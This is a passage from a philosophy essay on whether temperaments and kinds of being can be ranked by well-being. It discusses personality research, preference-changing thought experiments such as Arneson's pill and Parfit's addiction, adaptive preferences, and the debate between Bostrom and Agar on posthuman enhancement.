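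Causation may also run the other way. Poverty or an unhappy marriage could make people anxious as well as dissatisfied. Temperament can affect circumstances too, since an anxious person may avoid the work or company that would have made her happier. We can't tell from a correlation how much of her unhappiness would remain if her circumstances improved.

### Does a trait pay off only where it is common?

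A trait might be good for people only in a culture that welcomes it. Vogel (2026) reviews 30 publications on this question in *Cultural Alignment and Psychological Well-Being*. In one influential study of more than 7,000 people in 28 countries, Fulmer and colleagues found that extraversion was more closely associated with well-being in countries where it was more common. The same was true of "promotion focus", a tendency to pursue gains more than to avoid losses.

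Other researchers have found similar effects within countries. According to Vogel, open people do better in cities and neighbourhoods where many other people are open. *Regional Cultures and the Psychological Geography of Switzerland* (Götz et al., 2018) found that people's well-being depended partly on how well their personality fitted the region they lived in. But only some of the Big Five traits show these effects consistently, and most of the data come from Western and industrialised countries.

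The best evidence for fit concerns religiosity, which is not a temperament, though it may be a lasting part of someone's makeup. Gebauer and colleagues found that religious people had slightly higher self-esteem even in the least religious countries, where the association was 0.04. In the most religious countries it was 0.14. The difference of about 0.10 is roughly a third the size of the association between neuroticism and low self-esteem in the same data.

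We can sometimes rank makeups even when fit affects welfare. Extraverts might gain from living among other extraverts and still be happier than introverts everywhere, just as adaptable beings did better than placid ones in both of our settings. Finding that an association is stronger in some places doesn't show that it is ever reversed.

For neuroticism, a reversal seems unlikely in the settings that Gebauer and colleagues studied. Their estimates imply that its association with self-esteem shrinks from about −0.31 in an average country to about −0.24 in a country two standard deviations more religious, so neurotic people would be worse off in both by this measure. This isn't a full test of fit, because it compares countries by religiosity rather than by how neurotic their people are. Self-esteem is also only one part of well-being, though the pattern in the meta-analysis is similar.

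Gebauer and colleagues found that neurotic and agreeable people gained more self-esteem than others from being as religious as the people around them. People who were low in both traits, and high in openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, had lower self-esteem when they matched their culture in this way. A calm and outgoing person may therefore depend less on finding the right surroundings, which helps anyone who can't choose where to live.

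The evidence supports ranking calm temperaments above anxious ones fairly generally, at least by how people feel. It gives much less support to ranking open people above conventional ones. Openness is only weakly associated with well-being on average, and how well open people do seems to depend partly on their neighbours. People also tend to move to places that suit them, so some of the apparent benefit of living in such a place may come from being free to move.

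### Is happiness set for life?

If anxious temperaments are worse to have, it matters whether people can change them. Many psychologists once thought that each person has a hedonic set point, a level of happiness they return to after good or bad events.

The best-known evidence for a set point comes from *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen's 1996 study of middle-aged twins born in Minnesota. They found that income, education, marriage and religious commitment each explained no more than about 3% of the differences in well-being between people, while genetic differences explained between 44% and 52%. When they retested some of the twins years later, a person's earlier score predicted their identical twin's later score about 80% as well as the twin's own earlier score did. Lykken and Tellegen inferred that genes account for about 80% of the stable part of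 well-being. They suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller, a remark that Lykken later took back.

He was right to take it back. A heritability estimate measures how much of the difference between people in a particular population comes from their genes. We can't use it to predict what would happen if their circumstances changed or if they had a treatment that few of them had tried. Height is highly heritable, but whole populations have grown taller as their diets improved.

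Studies that follow the same people for many years also show that happiness can change permanently. In 2007 Richard Lucas used German and British national surveys to study people who became disabled. The German survey followed 679 of them, on average for about seven years before the disability began and seven years after. Their life satisfaction fell when they became disabled and recovered little afterwards. Across the two surveys, the falls ranged from 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations.

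These studies compare each person's ratings with their own earlier ones, which avoids some of the problems with comparing different people. People might still change how they use the scale. But if they had come to expect less from life, their ratings should have risen again, and they mostly didn't. The difficulty of adjusting to a new way of life doesn't seem to explain the result either, since it should fade over seven years.

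Lucas's findings don't refute Barnes. People who become disabled often lose work, income and company, and researchers can't easily separate the effects of these losses from those of the disability itself using survey data. The findings also provide no evidence about people disabled since birth. But they show that a person's makeup doesn't always bring them back to the same level of happiness.

### Can people change their temperament?

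Lucas's participants became less happy because their lives changed, and their temperament may have stayed the same. To find out whether temperament can change, we need to measure people's traits before and after something that might alter them.

Culture may be one influence on how personality changes. Vogel reports longitudinal research in which people whose personality suited their surroundings changed less over time than people whose personality didn't. People may also become more or less agreeable or open as they adapt to local religious norms.

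Treatment can work faster. In 2017 Brent Roberts and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 207 studies that measured personality traits during an intervention, usually psychotherapy. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 64th. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, changed most, by about 0.57 standard deviations, followed by extraversion. People with anxiety disorders changed more than people in treatment for substance use, and the type of therapy made little difference.

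If the whole correlation of −0.46 between neuroticism and well-being came from neuroticism lowering well-being, reducing neuroticism by 0.57 standard deviations would raise well-being by about 0.26 standard deviations (0.57 × 0.46). That gain would be worthwhile, but smaller than any of the falls in well-being that Lucas found after disability. The real effect could be smaller still, since part of the correlation probably has other causes.

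It is also unclear whether therapy changes people's temperament or only their present state. People often seek help when they feel worst, and someone recovering from depression will describe herself as calmer and more outgoing than she was a few months earlier. She may just be returning to her usual self. But Roberts and colleagues found similar changes in controlled experiments and in interventions outside the clinic, and the changes persisted in studies that followed people after treatment ended. This is good evidence that the improvement isn't just a passing mood. However, most studies are too short to show whether it lasts for decades, and they rely heavily on self-reports.

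The case of a Scottish woman with unusual genes suggests that much larger differences in temperament are possible. Abdella Habib and colleagues described it in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2019. At 66 she needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had often burned or cut herself without feeling it. She also had the lowest possible scores on standard anxiety and depression questionnaires, and said she never panicked, even in dangerous situations.

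The researchers found that she was missing a piece of DNA in a gene they named FAAH-OUT. She also had a common variant of a neighbouring gene, FAAH, which produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that affects pain and mood. Her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide, which probably helps explain why she felt so little pain and anxiety.

Her case shows that a person can live into old age with very little pain or fear, but not that most people would be better off with her genes. She had memory lapses all her life, and doctors found severe hip damage that had caused her no pain. Someone like her might do well near a good hospital but badly where an untreated wound could kill. She was also born with this makeup, so we can't tell from her case whether a treatment could give an anxious adult her calm, or do so without taking away the pain that warns people of injury.

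## Does the power to change makeups require a standard that applies to all of them?

Suppose doctors developed a safe treatment that made anxious adults as calm as the Scottish woman who hardly ever felt fear. Someone would have to decide who should have it, and on what grounds. The need for such decisions suggests an argument for an ethics that covers every kind of being:

1. People can change makeups, both their own and those of other beings.
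2. Anyone who changes a makeup needs a ground for choosing the new one over the old.
3. The standards that come with each makeup may favour that makeup, or conflict with the standards of another.
4. So the choice requires a standard that is valid for all makeups.
5. Favourable states, meaning experiences that feel good to the being who has them, supply this standard.
6. So we should cultivate favourable states in every kind of being.

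We can accept that people can change makeups. Therapy, for example, makes many people less neurotic. Nobody can turn a pig into Socrates, but the argument requires only that some changes are possible.

People who change a makeup need a reason to do so, but they needn't think the new makeup is better to have. For example, a court might order treatment for a violent man to protect his neighbours. And, as we saw with placid and keen, a choice between two makeups can be reasonable even if neither is better.

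*The Desire Machine*, a paper on what happens when people change their desires, gives a reason to expect a makeup's own standard to rank it above others. People tend to bring about what they want, and they would stop trying if they stopped wanting it. Losing almost any desire therefore looks like a mistake when judged by the desires a person has now. By this reasoning, children who want to be astronauts should never give up the ambition.

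Not all desires work this way. I may want coffee tomorrow only if I still like it then, in which case losing the taste for it wouldn't make me worse off by my present standards. Some people also dislike their own makeup. An anxious person may long to be calm, and be glad afterwards that she changed. If she approves of the change both before and after, she doesn't need a further standard to decide whether to make it.

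Sometimes the two sets of standards do conflict, as they did for Voorhoeve's artist who might become a banker. A standard valid for both would then be useful, but that doesn't show that one exists. A winning system would also be useful to a gambler at a fair roulette wheel, even though no such system exists. The artist could instead decide by the values he has now, while admitting that as a banker he would decide differently and be no more mistaken.

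Relying on existing values is less satisfactory when we change someone else. A keeper who could drug a solitary animal into enjoying company can't consult its values, because the animal has no preferences between makeups. The keeper can benefit the animal this way only if there is some truth about whether its life would go better after the drug. If there is no such truth, the keeper may have a good reason to leave the animal alone.

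### Does the possibility of change make a ranking true?

If sociable animals have better lives than solitary ones, they already did before anyone invented the keeper's drug. If there was no fact about this before, inventing the drug does not create one. The drug only gives the keeper a reason to compare the two lives, just as a new road between two towns gives people a reason to ask which is warmer without affecting the temperature in either.

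The drug does make the ranking useful. Before it was available, nobody could have had a duty to make the animal sociable, because nobody was able to. Change can also provide evidence, since people who have had two temperaments can tell us something about both. And it can affect how good a makeup is for whoever has it. Being born anxious is less of a misfortune where there is a cure, just as being born short-sighted is where there are opticians. But in all these cases we are learning about a ranking, using it or changing the circumstances it applies to, and our need for a ranking doesn't make it true.

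Anyone who seriously asks whether to change a makeup may have to assume that there is a right answer. But the artist can assume that there is an answer that is right given what he cares about, without assuming that it would also be right for a banker, a pig or a solitary animal.

### Two ways to satisfy a preference

Even if we can't prove that a common standard exists, we can look for one. Preference satisfaction seems a fair candidate because it measures how far each being gets what it wants, without requiring a solitary animal to want company or a sociable one to want solitude.

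Dale Dorsey, among others, has discussed a problem for this proposal. A preference is satisfied when it matches the world, so if all that counts is that people's preferences are satisfied, changing a preference to fit the world is as good as changing the world to fit the preference.

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, examines what this means for preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that maximises the satisfaction of preferences overall. World-directed utilitarians try to satisfy people's actual preferences without changing them. If Ben is starving, they give him food. Preference-directed utilitarians change the preferences instead, so they would make Ben want to die. The purely preference-directed view is hard to believe, as this example suggests. Zinke considers a liberal version that allows both methods.

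Changing preferences sometimes seems right. Ann is a teenager who wants to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents could encourage an interest in painting or sport. Later she wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, while her fiancé Ben wants to go to the sea, and they can afford only one trip. They can't both get what they want unless at least one of them changes their preference.

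But the liberal view seems to go too far. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, for example, she will strongly prefer that it died on a Tuesday. She need not feel anything about it, since satisfying a preference requires no feelings. If satisfied preferences are all that matters, we should use the machine on everyone.

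We might object that people have preferences about their own preferences, and most would strongly prefer not to have theirs changed. Zinke replies that the machine could change these higher-order preferences first, and then nobody would object when it changed the rest.

Zinke suggests avoiding this result with a rule that we satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if they are impossible to satisfy. Under this rule, we would feed Ben and help Ann give up singing. However, a preference utilitarian has no obvious reason to accept the rule. If we justify it by appealing to Ann's autonomy, or to her being the author of her own preferences, we are valuing something besides satisfied preferences.

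### Can a standard for desires stop the machine?

Some philosophers have tried to find a reason within a person's own desires. They suggest that a change of desire is rational if it makes her desires more coherent, for example by removing a conflict between what she wants and what she wants to want. On this view, she shouldn't enter the machine, because the desires it would give her are not a coherent extension of the ones she has now.

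*The Desire Machine* objects that growing up would fail the same test, because an adult's desires are not a more coherent version of those she had at five. Coherence is also too easy to achieve, since someone with no desires has no conflicts among them. Dorsey's own account of coherence concerns beliefs about value rather than desires, and it adds evidence from people's judgments of lives they have actually lived. But someone who came out of the machine would judge her life to be excellent.

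The paper proposes that desires can be fitting or unfitting, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. A satisfied desire benefits a person more the more fitting it is. Suppose she has 60 satisfied desires of equal strength outside the machine, with an average fittingness of 0.8, and 200 inside it, with an average of 0.1. Her welfare is then 48 outside and 20 inside. Many of her new desires are unfitting because they involve approving of injustice, or because she has become lethargic and no longer wants anything to be different.

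This standard for desires does not depend on what anyone happens to want, but it can still give different results for different beings. It is fitting for a dog to want dog food, but not for its owner to want it. So it looks like the kind of standard that the argument from changing makeups requires.

The appeal to fitting desires works well if an engineer changes only a person's desires. But the problem returns if the engineer can also change the rest of her makeup, and what is fitting for her depends on that makeup. The engineer could turn her into a being for whom it is fitting to want little more than food and a warm bed, and then supply both. Every desire she had left would be fitting and satisfied. To say that she had lost something, we would have to compare the value of satisfying a dog's fitting desires with that of satisfying a human's, which is the question about ranking makeups that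 we started with.

### Parfit's harmless addiction

In a less drastic case, the engineer adds a single desire. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You always have plenty of the drug, and the injections cause no pleasure, pain or side effects.

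A hedonist will say that the drug doesn't affect your welfare, because it doesn't affect your pleasure or pain. A list theorist will probably agree, unless dependence on a drug counts as a small loss of freedom. But a desire theorist who adds up all your satisfied desires and subtracts the frustrated ones has to say that Parfit has made you better off, which is hard to believe. If your desire for the injection has a strength of 50 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5, then on this view you gain 45 units every morning, or more than 16,000 a year.

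The desire theorist might ignore any desire that you would prefer not to have. As Parfit points out, someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire that the agony stop, so this revision implies that agony isn't bad for her.

He recommends counting only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to be an addict, and the theory ignores the separate desires you have each morning because you took them into account in forming that preference. This gives the right answer for you, but it would be an odd standard for makeups in general. A pig wants food, warmth and company but presumably has no preferences about its life as a whole, so nothing would be good or bad for it if only global preferences counted.

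Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, gives desire theorists a better reply by questioning the example. In the example, you want the injection very strongly, know that you are getting it, and still want it as it happens, yet feel no pleasure at all. Heathwood doubts that this is possible. It also conflicts with Parfit's own theory of pleasure, on which an experience is pleasant if you want it while you are having it. If you do enjoy the injections, Parfit has done nothing worse than a friend who introduces you to a harmless food that you come to crave and can have every day. You might still wish you weren't "addicted", but someone with a strict religious upbringing might also wish not to enjoy innocent pleasures, and is better off enjoying them.

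You might really feel no pleasure from the injection. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want to do whatever they voluntarily do, while in the other sense they want only what attracts them. A man who longs to go for a walk may visit a depressed acquaintance instead because he thinks he should. He wants to make the visit only in the behavioural sense. Heathwood thinks only desires that involve genuine attraction matter to welfare. So if the injection doesn't appeal to you and you just find yourself driven to take it, getting it doesn't benefit you. If it does appeal to you, you will probably enjoy it, and it is no longer strange to say that you benefit.

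This reply makes preferences harder to engineer, because producing a compulsion and then satisfying it is not enough. But it doesn't rule out engineering real enthusiasm.

### Arneson's pill

Richard Arneson imagines being offered a pill that would change his desires. He is married to Sam and devoted to his family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would replace these attachments with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These desires are easy to fulfil, so he would satisfy more desires over his lifetime. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post about the example, adds that he would have more pleasure, and that he is already happy and would remain so without the pill.

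With these additions, hedonists have to say that the pill would be good for Arneson. So do desire theorists who judge each life by the desires he would have while living it. List theorists can say that he would lose love, friendship and achievement, and that more pleasure might not make up for them. But their answer depends on what replaces his attachments. In the post's version of the case, he abandons his family to read about science all day, and knowledge is on most lists.

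A desire theorist could judge the pill by Arneson's actual desires, which oppose it. Heathwood describes a problem with this in a similar case, the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will make you want them all. If only your actual desires count, the new life would be worse for you if you refuse it and better for you if you accept, because the drug will have changed your desires. Actual desires also give the wrong answer in simpler cases. Someone who has no desire to try an unfamiliar dish may be better off trying it if she would love it.

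Parfit found the same problem in an ordinary choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. He might be glad of whichever he chose. His gladness at having stayed home wouldn't show that this was the better choice, because gladness at having gone to the party would equally have supported the opposite conclusion. Parfit's solution is to compare how strong the preferences would be. If he would be very glad to have read the play and only mildly glad to have gone out, he should read the play. This is sensible for choosing how to spend an evening, but it favours any option that produces enough gladness, including Arneson's pill.

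Heathwood accepts that the Brand-New Life would be better for you, but would turn it down and doesn't think that refusing it is irrational. Parfit also rejected the view that a rational person's supreme aim must be for his own life to go as well as possible. On this reply, the theory of welfare is correct, but we don't always have to choose the life with the most welfare. The forum post cites Dorsey for the similar idea that Arneson may owe it to himself, or to his attachments, to honour them. This would give him a reason to refuse the pill even if it would raise his welfare.

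It is disputed whether such a reason could be prudential, meaning that it concerns his own good. *The Desire Machine* objects that only a person's well-being seems able to determine what she ought to do for her own sake, especially if we begin from her desires. But Arneson's reason might not be prudential, since he might refuse out of love for Sam rather than concern for his own welfare.

The post argues that the pill would be worse for Arneson. It defends a preference-affecting view, on which we should satisfy the preferences people have but have no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them. Suppose he gets 70 units of satisfaction from his present attachments if he refuses the pill. If he takes it, frustrating those attachments counts as −30 units and satisfying his new desires adds 120. The total with the pill is then 90, which is better than 70. But if satisfying the new desires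 doesn't count, the total with the pill is −30, which is worse than 70.

This explains why the pill is a bad choice, but it would also make some good changes seem pointless. A teacher who helps a bored child love music gives her a new desire and the means to satisfy it. On the preference-affecting view, the pleasure she takes in music as an adult can justify the lessons only if it serves something she already wanted, or would have wanted anyway. The post mentions a compromise that counts new preferences only if they bring a large enough gain, though its author thinks even this imposes too much on people. The compromise could allow the music lessons and forbid the pill, but we would need a way to decide how large a gain is enough.

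Alternatively, we could say that Arneson's old and new attitudes are too different to compare. As Arneson points out, we should then be neither glad nor sorry for a friend who swallowed the pill by accident. Most of us would be sorry, and would have stopped the friend if we could. The post suggests that people may one day face this question in practice if they can reprogram conscious artificial minds.

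### Wanting less because one has less

Even without a pill, people can come to want what is easy to get. Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor all their lives may learn to want only what seems possible and to take pleasure in small mercies. If we measure their welfare by pleasure or satisfied desires, we may not notice how deprived they are. Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India, where only men could rise to the better-paid jobs. Jayamma did not protest, because she took this to be how things were.

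List theorists can say that someone in Jayamma's position lacks important goods, such as fair pay and the chance to develop her abilities, whether or not she wants them. This seems right, but Barnes's warning against dismissing disabled people's satisfaction applies here too. Ann also adapts to limited options when she gives up singing, and she is better off for it. So the fact that someone formed a preference because she couldn't have anything else doesn't show that the preference is defective. A list theorist needs independent evidence that what the person has stopped wanting would be good for her.

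Hedonists have to accept that if a deprived person really feels as good as a rich one, she is doing equally well. Their best reply is that deprived people rarely do feel as good. People can get used to low wages without getting used to hunger, exhaustion or the death of a child. Even someone who is fairly content might be much happier with more money and more choice. A hedonist can therefore say that adaptation reduces the harm of deprivation without denying that there is a harm.

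Desire theorists can appeal to what the person would want if she knew what else was possible. This helps if she has never heard of women doing the better-paid work, but less if she knows about it and has learned not to care, because more information may not bring the desire back. Desire theorists can still point to other things she wants that higher pay would help her get, such as food and schooling for her children.

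Adaptive preferences also show why it matters who does the adapting. Suppose a government could build a clinic for 100 units of money, or spend 10 on persuading villagers not to want one. If both would satisfy equally many preferences, a liberal preference utilitarian should choose persuasion and spend the rest elsewhere. Zinke's rule forbids this because the government is able to build the clinic. The villagers could also object more simply that untreated illness would still hurt and kill them.

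### Could good feelings be the standard?

Given the villagers' objection, perhaps we should look at how beings feel instead of whether they get what they want. Pain seems bad for beings of every makeup, and pleasure is plausibly good for any being that can feel it. A clinic that relieves a patient's pain benefits the patient in a way that a campaign about clinics doesn't.

Railton (2006), in *The Problem of Well-Being*, gives a reason for caution by comparing people's sense of well-being to a meter on a racing boat that shows changes in speed. At any constant speed, fast or slow, the needle rests at zero. It moves up when the boat accelerates and down when it slows, so the crew can tell whether an adjustment to the sails is working. Railton suggests that we can similarly tell from good and bad feelings whether our progress towards our present goals is speeding up or slowing down. This would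 explain why people who get a raise of 10% to 15% are pleased at first, but after 12 to 18 months are usually no happier than they were before the raise.

If feelings mainly track progress towards goals, we can't easily use them to decide which goals to have. A being with trivial goals and a being with great ones might feel equally good while making equal progress. If someone altered a being's makeup so that the being always felt good, its feelings would no longer track its progress, and it couldn't use them to work out how to adjust its actions.

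A hedonist can reply that a feeling's function doesn't determine its value. Sweetness may have helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, but people can enjoy it in a drink with no sugar. Lucas's surveys of people who became disabled also suggest that not all feelings fade in the way Railton's comparison implies. So Railton's account is compatible with pleasure being good in itself. But it does mean that anyone who wants to increase pleasure by changing a makeup has to ask what function the old feelings served, and whether the being could stay safe and active without them.

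Good feelings might therefore supply a standard that applies to every being that can feel. The case for this rests on what pleasure and pain are like, not on anyone's need for such a standard. Good feelings need not be the only standard, since a list theorist can count pleasure as a good for every being and still advise Arneson to keep his marriage.

Even if a change would make a being feel better, that may not be enough to justify making it. Suppose one animal is terrified in every enclosure the keeper has tried, and the keeper's drug would end its terror. By any of the theories we have considered, this animal has little to lose by taking the drug. Another animal is content on its own, and the drug would make it slightly happier in a group than it is now alone. To justify giving it the drug, the keeper would have to know that the extra happiness was worth more than whatever the animal now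 gets from solitude, and that it would lose nothing else of value to it.

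## Is it good for someone to become a different kind of being?

The keeper's drug would give the solitary animal a taste for company and leave most of its psychological makeup unchanged. A treatment that also transformed its memory, intelligence and emotions might turn it into a different kind of being. Even if the new creature had an excellent life, it would be harder to say that the treatment had benefited the original animal.

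Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in terms of humans becoming "posthuman". In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being whose health, thinking or emotional capacity goes far beyond what any human could now reach without new technology. He imagines someone who has just turned 170, feels stronger than ever, and discusses thoughts and feelings that no present human could have. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most of us to become posthuman. These are separate claims, because a life can be good for the beings who live it even if becoming such a being would not be good for us.

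### Agar's argument from species-relativism

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the present human range, but rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond it. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he appeals to species-relativism, the view that what members of one species rightly value may lack value for members of another. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post by John Danaher, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

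1. Humans should pursue policies that promote or honour their values, and should not pursue policies that don't.
2. Experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So radical enhancement may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

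The last step needs another premise, since a policy that may turn out badly may also turn out well. Agar relies on a precautionary principle, on which even a small chance of a particularly bad outcome can rule out a policy. Danaher replies that we can conclude little from this until Agar specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what we should do about it. Refusing enhancement is also risky by human standards, because a ban might deny people the longer lives and greater abilities that Agar accepts they want. If the mere possibility of failing to promote human values ruled out a policy, it would rule out the ban too.

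The third premise depends on what a species is. Agar uses a standard biological definition, on which members of a species can breed with one another but not with outsiders. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) doubts that radical enhancement would stop people from having children with ordinary humans. He also points out that Agar's main worries don't depend on whether it would. For example, Agar fears that people who no longer aged would become terrified of death, which could happen even if they could still have children with ordinary humans.

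Agar illustrates the second premise with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with "pod people", who have no emotions and want above all to convert everyone else. He thinks being a pod person isn't objectively bad, since pod people are satisfied with their lives. But he thinks a human would be making a mistake by becoming one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards.

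In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies agrees that people can have reason to resist becoming a different kind of being, but doubts that species has much to do with it. A young radical who dreads becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father has a reason to avoid it, even though she would still be human. And someone who had always hated having emotions might lose little by joining the emotionless pod people. For Davies, the strength of a person's reason depends on how much she cares about what she would lose, whether or not other humans care about it too.

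### No better, or not better for me?

A human might be right to refuse the pod life because it is no better than a human life, or because it is better but not better for her. Bostrom finds both reasons in the objection that it would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron. The first is that a thriving clover is as well off as a thriving rhododendron, in which case the rhododendron doesn't rank above the clover. The second is that the clover would cease to exist, which could be true even if the rhododendron did rank above it.

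In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar writes that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee. He thinks his own values make it prudentially wrong for him to become either. Because this claim is about what he should do given his values, he can defend it without showing that posthumans have worse lives than humans. Even if someone proved that posthumans had better lives, he might still have good reason to stay as he is. So the fact that people reasonably refuse a makeup doesn't show that it is worse to have.

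Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives are better. Posthumans could live in so many more ways than humans can that it would be surprising if all the best lives were human. This is plausible, but the worst lives might be posthuman too, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be horrible. The argument also concerns only what it is good to be, so he needs a further argument that we could benefit from becoming posthuman.

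Part of his case is that many human interests depend on our present makeup. Humans need sleep, for instance, but this gives us no reason to remain beings who need it. Someone who became a posthuman and could do without sleep would not be missing anything that was still good for her. This reply works for needs that disappear along with the makeup that produced them, but not for a woman's desire to go on loving her husband.

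### Values we can't yet enjoy

Agar assumes that something only posthumans could appreciate would not be a value for us. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) rejects this assumption and borrows a dispositional theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis's test of whether a thing counts among your values is whether, once perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as you could, you would want to want it.

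On this theory, your values depend on how you would respond under these conditions, not on how you respond now. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, and a piece of music can be a value for you even if you never hear it. People have cravings they would rather be without, such as a smoker's craving for cigarettes, so the theory defines your values by what you would want to want. Some goods that only posthumans could enjoy might therefore be values for us already, in which case we could pursue them without replacing our values with theirs.

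Agar objects that dogs have a much better sense of smell than we do, but we don't conclude that we should adopt any of their values. He asks why posthumans' superior minds should give us a reason to adopt posthuman values. Bostrom answers in one of the two letters in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007). He agrees that we needn't defer to posthumans, who might be brilliant but morally corrupt. But he claims that if we examine our own values, we will find some that we could fully realise only with posthuman capacities. For example, people still want to avoid cancer at seventy. Bostrom estimates that if we eliminated lethal diseases and other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would be about a thousand years.

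This reply also applies to the dogs. A perfumer might love to have a dog's nose because she could use it for something she already cares about, without having to share a dog's interests.

The reply is convincing for health, because we know what health is like and want more of it, but less so for emotions that nobody has ever felt. Bostrom compares us to children, who can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love. But to acquaint a ten-year-old fully with romantic love, we might have to give her an older person's mind, and we would then find out what the older person wanted. Similarly, if we could become acquainted with posthuman emotions only by acquiring a posthuman makeup, our reaction might reveal only the values that came with that makeup. Lewis's theory can show that these emotions are values for us now only if our present dispositions would survive the acquaintance.

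Bostrom treats people's desire for more health and understanding as evidence for his case, but he thinks this evidence could be overturned and doesn't claim that the theory proves him right. Even if everyone thought it desirable to become posthuman, they might all be wrong by Lewis's test, since nobody is perfectly informed or perfectly acquainted with such a life.

### Keeping what one already values

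In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar puts more weight on what he calls transformative change, a change in someone's mental or physical characteristics that warrants a significant change in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. Someone who changes in this way may, like Voorhoeve's artist, later be glad of a choice that was wrong by the values she had when she made it.

Blackford points out that people make transformative choices all the time, such as having children or training as doctors. They can do so sensibly because they already value some openness to change, including change in their values. They can also watch other parents and doctors to get an idea of what to expect. Nobody has yet been radically enhanced, so the first people to try it would have no such examples. Blackford takes this as a reason to proceed in small steps rather than to stay as we are.

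Agar is especially worried about relationships. If a woman becomes vastly more intelligent and her partner doesn't, she may come to relate to him as adults relate to children. If both are enhanced, their interests may diverge. Davies thinks Agar is too pessimistic. Two music lovers might outgrow Bach and still love music together, and even a couple with very different minds could enjoy food, sex and travel together. But Davies accepts that there is a real risk that the woman would find her old relationship meaningless.

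She might then find another partner and be happier than before. Davies uses an idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen to explain why she could still have a reason to refuse. Cohen thought that we should have some bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. We have a reason not to destroy a beautiful statue, for example, even if we could use the material to make a better one, though a large enough improvement could outweigh that reason. Most people already have this bias about their friends, and wouldn't drop an old friend for a new one just because the new one was kinder and more amusing.

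Someone who refuses enhancement for Cohen's reason can accept that the new makeup is better, and even that it would make her better off in every way, and still want to keep the marriage she has.

Davies concludes that many people have a reason to avoid radical cognitive enhancement, but not a decisive one. The reason applies only when the change is very large, and the benefits of such a change may outweigh it. The reason is also weaker for people who care less about their relationships or would be happy to become someone quite different.

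Davies doesn't think the same worry counts against a treatment that stops ageing. Agar argues that people who could expect to live for centuries would have so much to lose by dying that they would hardly leave the house. Suppose going to the cinema is worth two extra hours of life to you and carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. If you have 40 years left, you lose about 21 minutes of expected life by going, so the trip is worth it. If you have a thousand years left, you lose nearly nine hours, which is more than the trip is worth to you.

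Davies doubts that people would reason like this, since they rarely think about such small risks. Even if they did, they would still value their partners. Davies gives the example of Petra, who wants to hunt tigers. If we tell her that hunting them is illegal, she may give up the plan but still wish she could go. If we convince her that it is cruel, she will no longer want to go. People who stayed at home for fear of accidents would be like Petra in the first case. They would still want to be with the people they loved, and the longer they stayed away, the more reason they would have to take the risk.

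### Spinoza's horse

Cohen's reason applies even if the person who chooses enhancement lives to enjoy it, but she might not. In the preface to Part 4 of his *Ethics*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza remarks that changing a horse into a man would destroy it as completely as changing it into an insect. He is explaining that a thing becomes more perfect when it gains power to act according to its own nature, not when it exchanges this nature for another.

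Suppose a horse has 60 units of welfare ahead of it, and we could turn it into a man with 90. If the horse survived the change, it would gain 30 units. If Spinoza is right that the change would destroy the horse, it would lose all 60, and someone else would get the 90. The man might have a much better life than the horse could, and the world might be better for the exchange, but the horse would not have benefited.

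Whether Spinoza is right depends on what it takes for a being to survive. He assumes that a horse can't stop being a horse and still exist. But if an animal survives as long as enough of its brain keeps working, a horse might survive the gradual growth of a human mind. We seem to accept that a being can survive a similar change when we say that McMahan's injured Superchimp has suffered a terrible loss, since it must still exist to be worse off than before.

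In Bostrom's example, Joe Bloggs might agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. But to become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, and it is doubtful that he would still exist. If Bloggs's own life was worth living, the change might then be bad for him. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman could be different, because people could gain new capacities while keeping most of what they already had.

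### Does gradual change make a difference?

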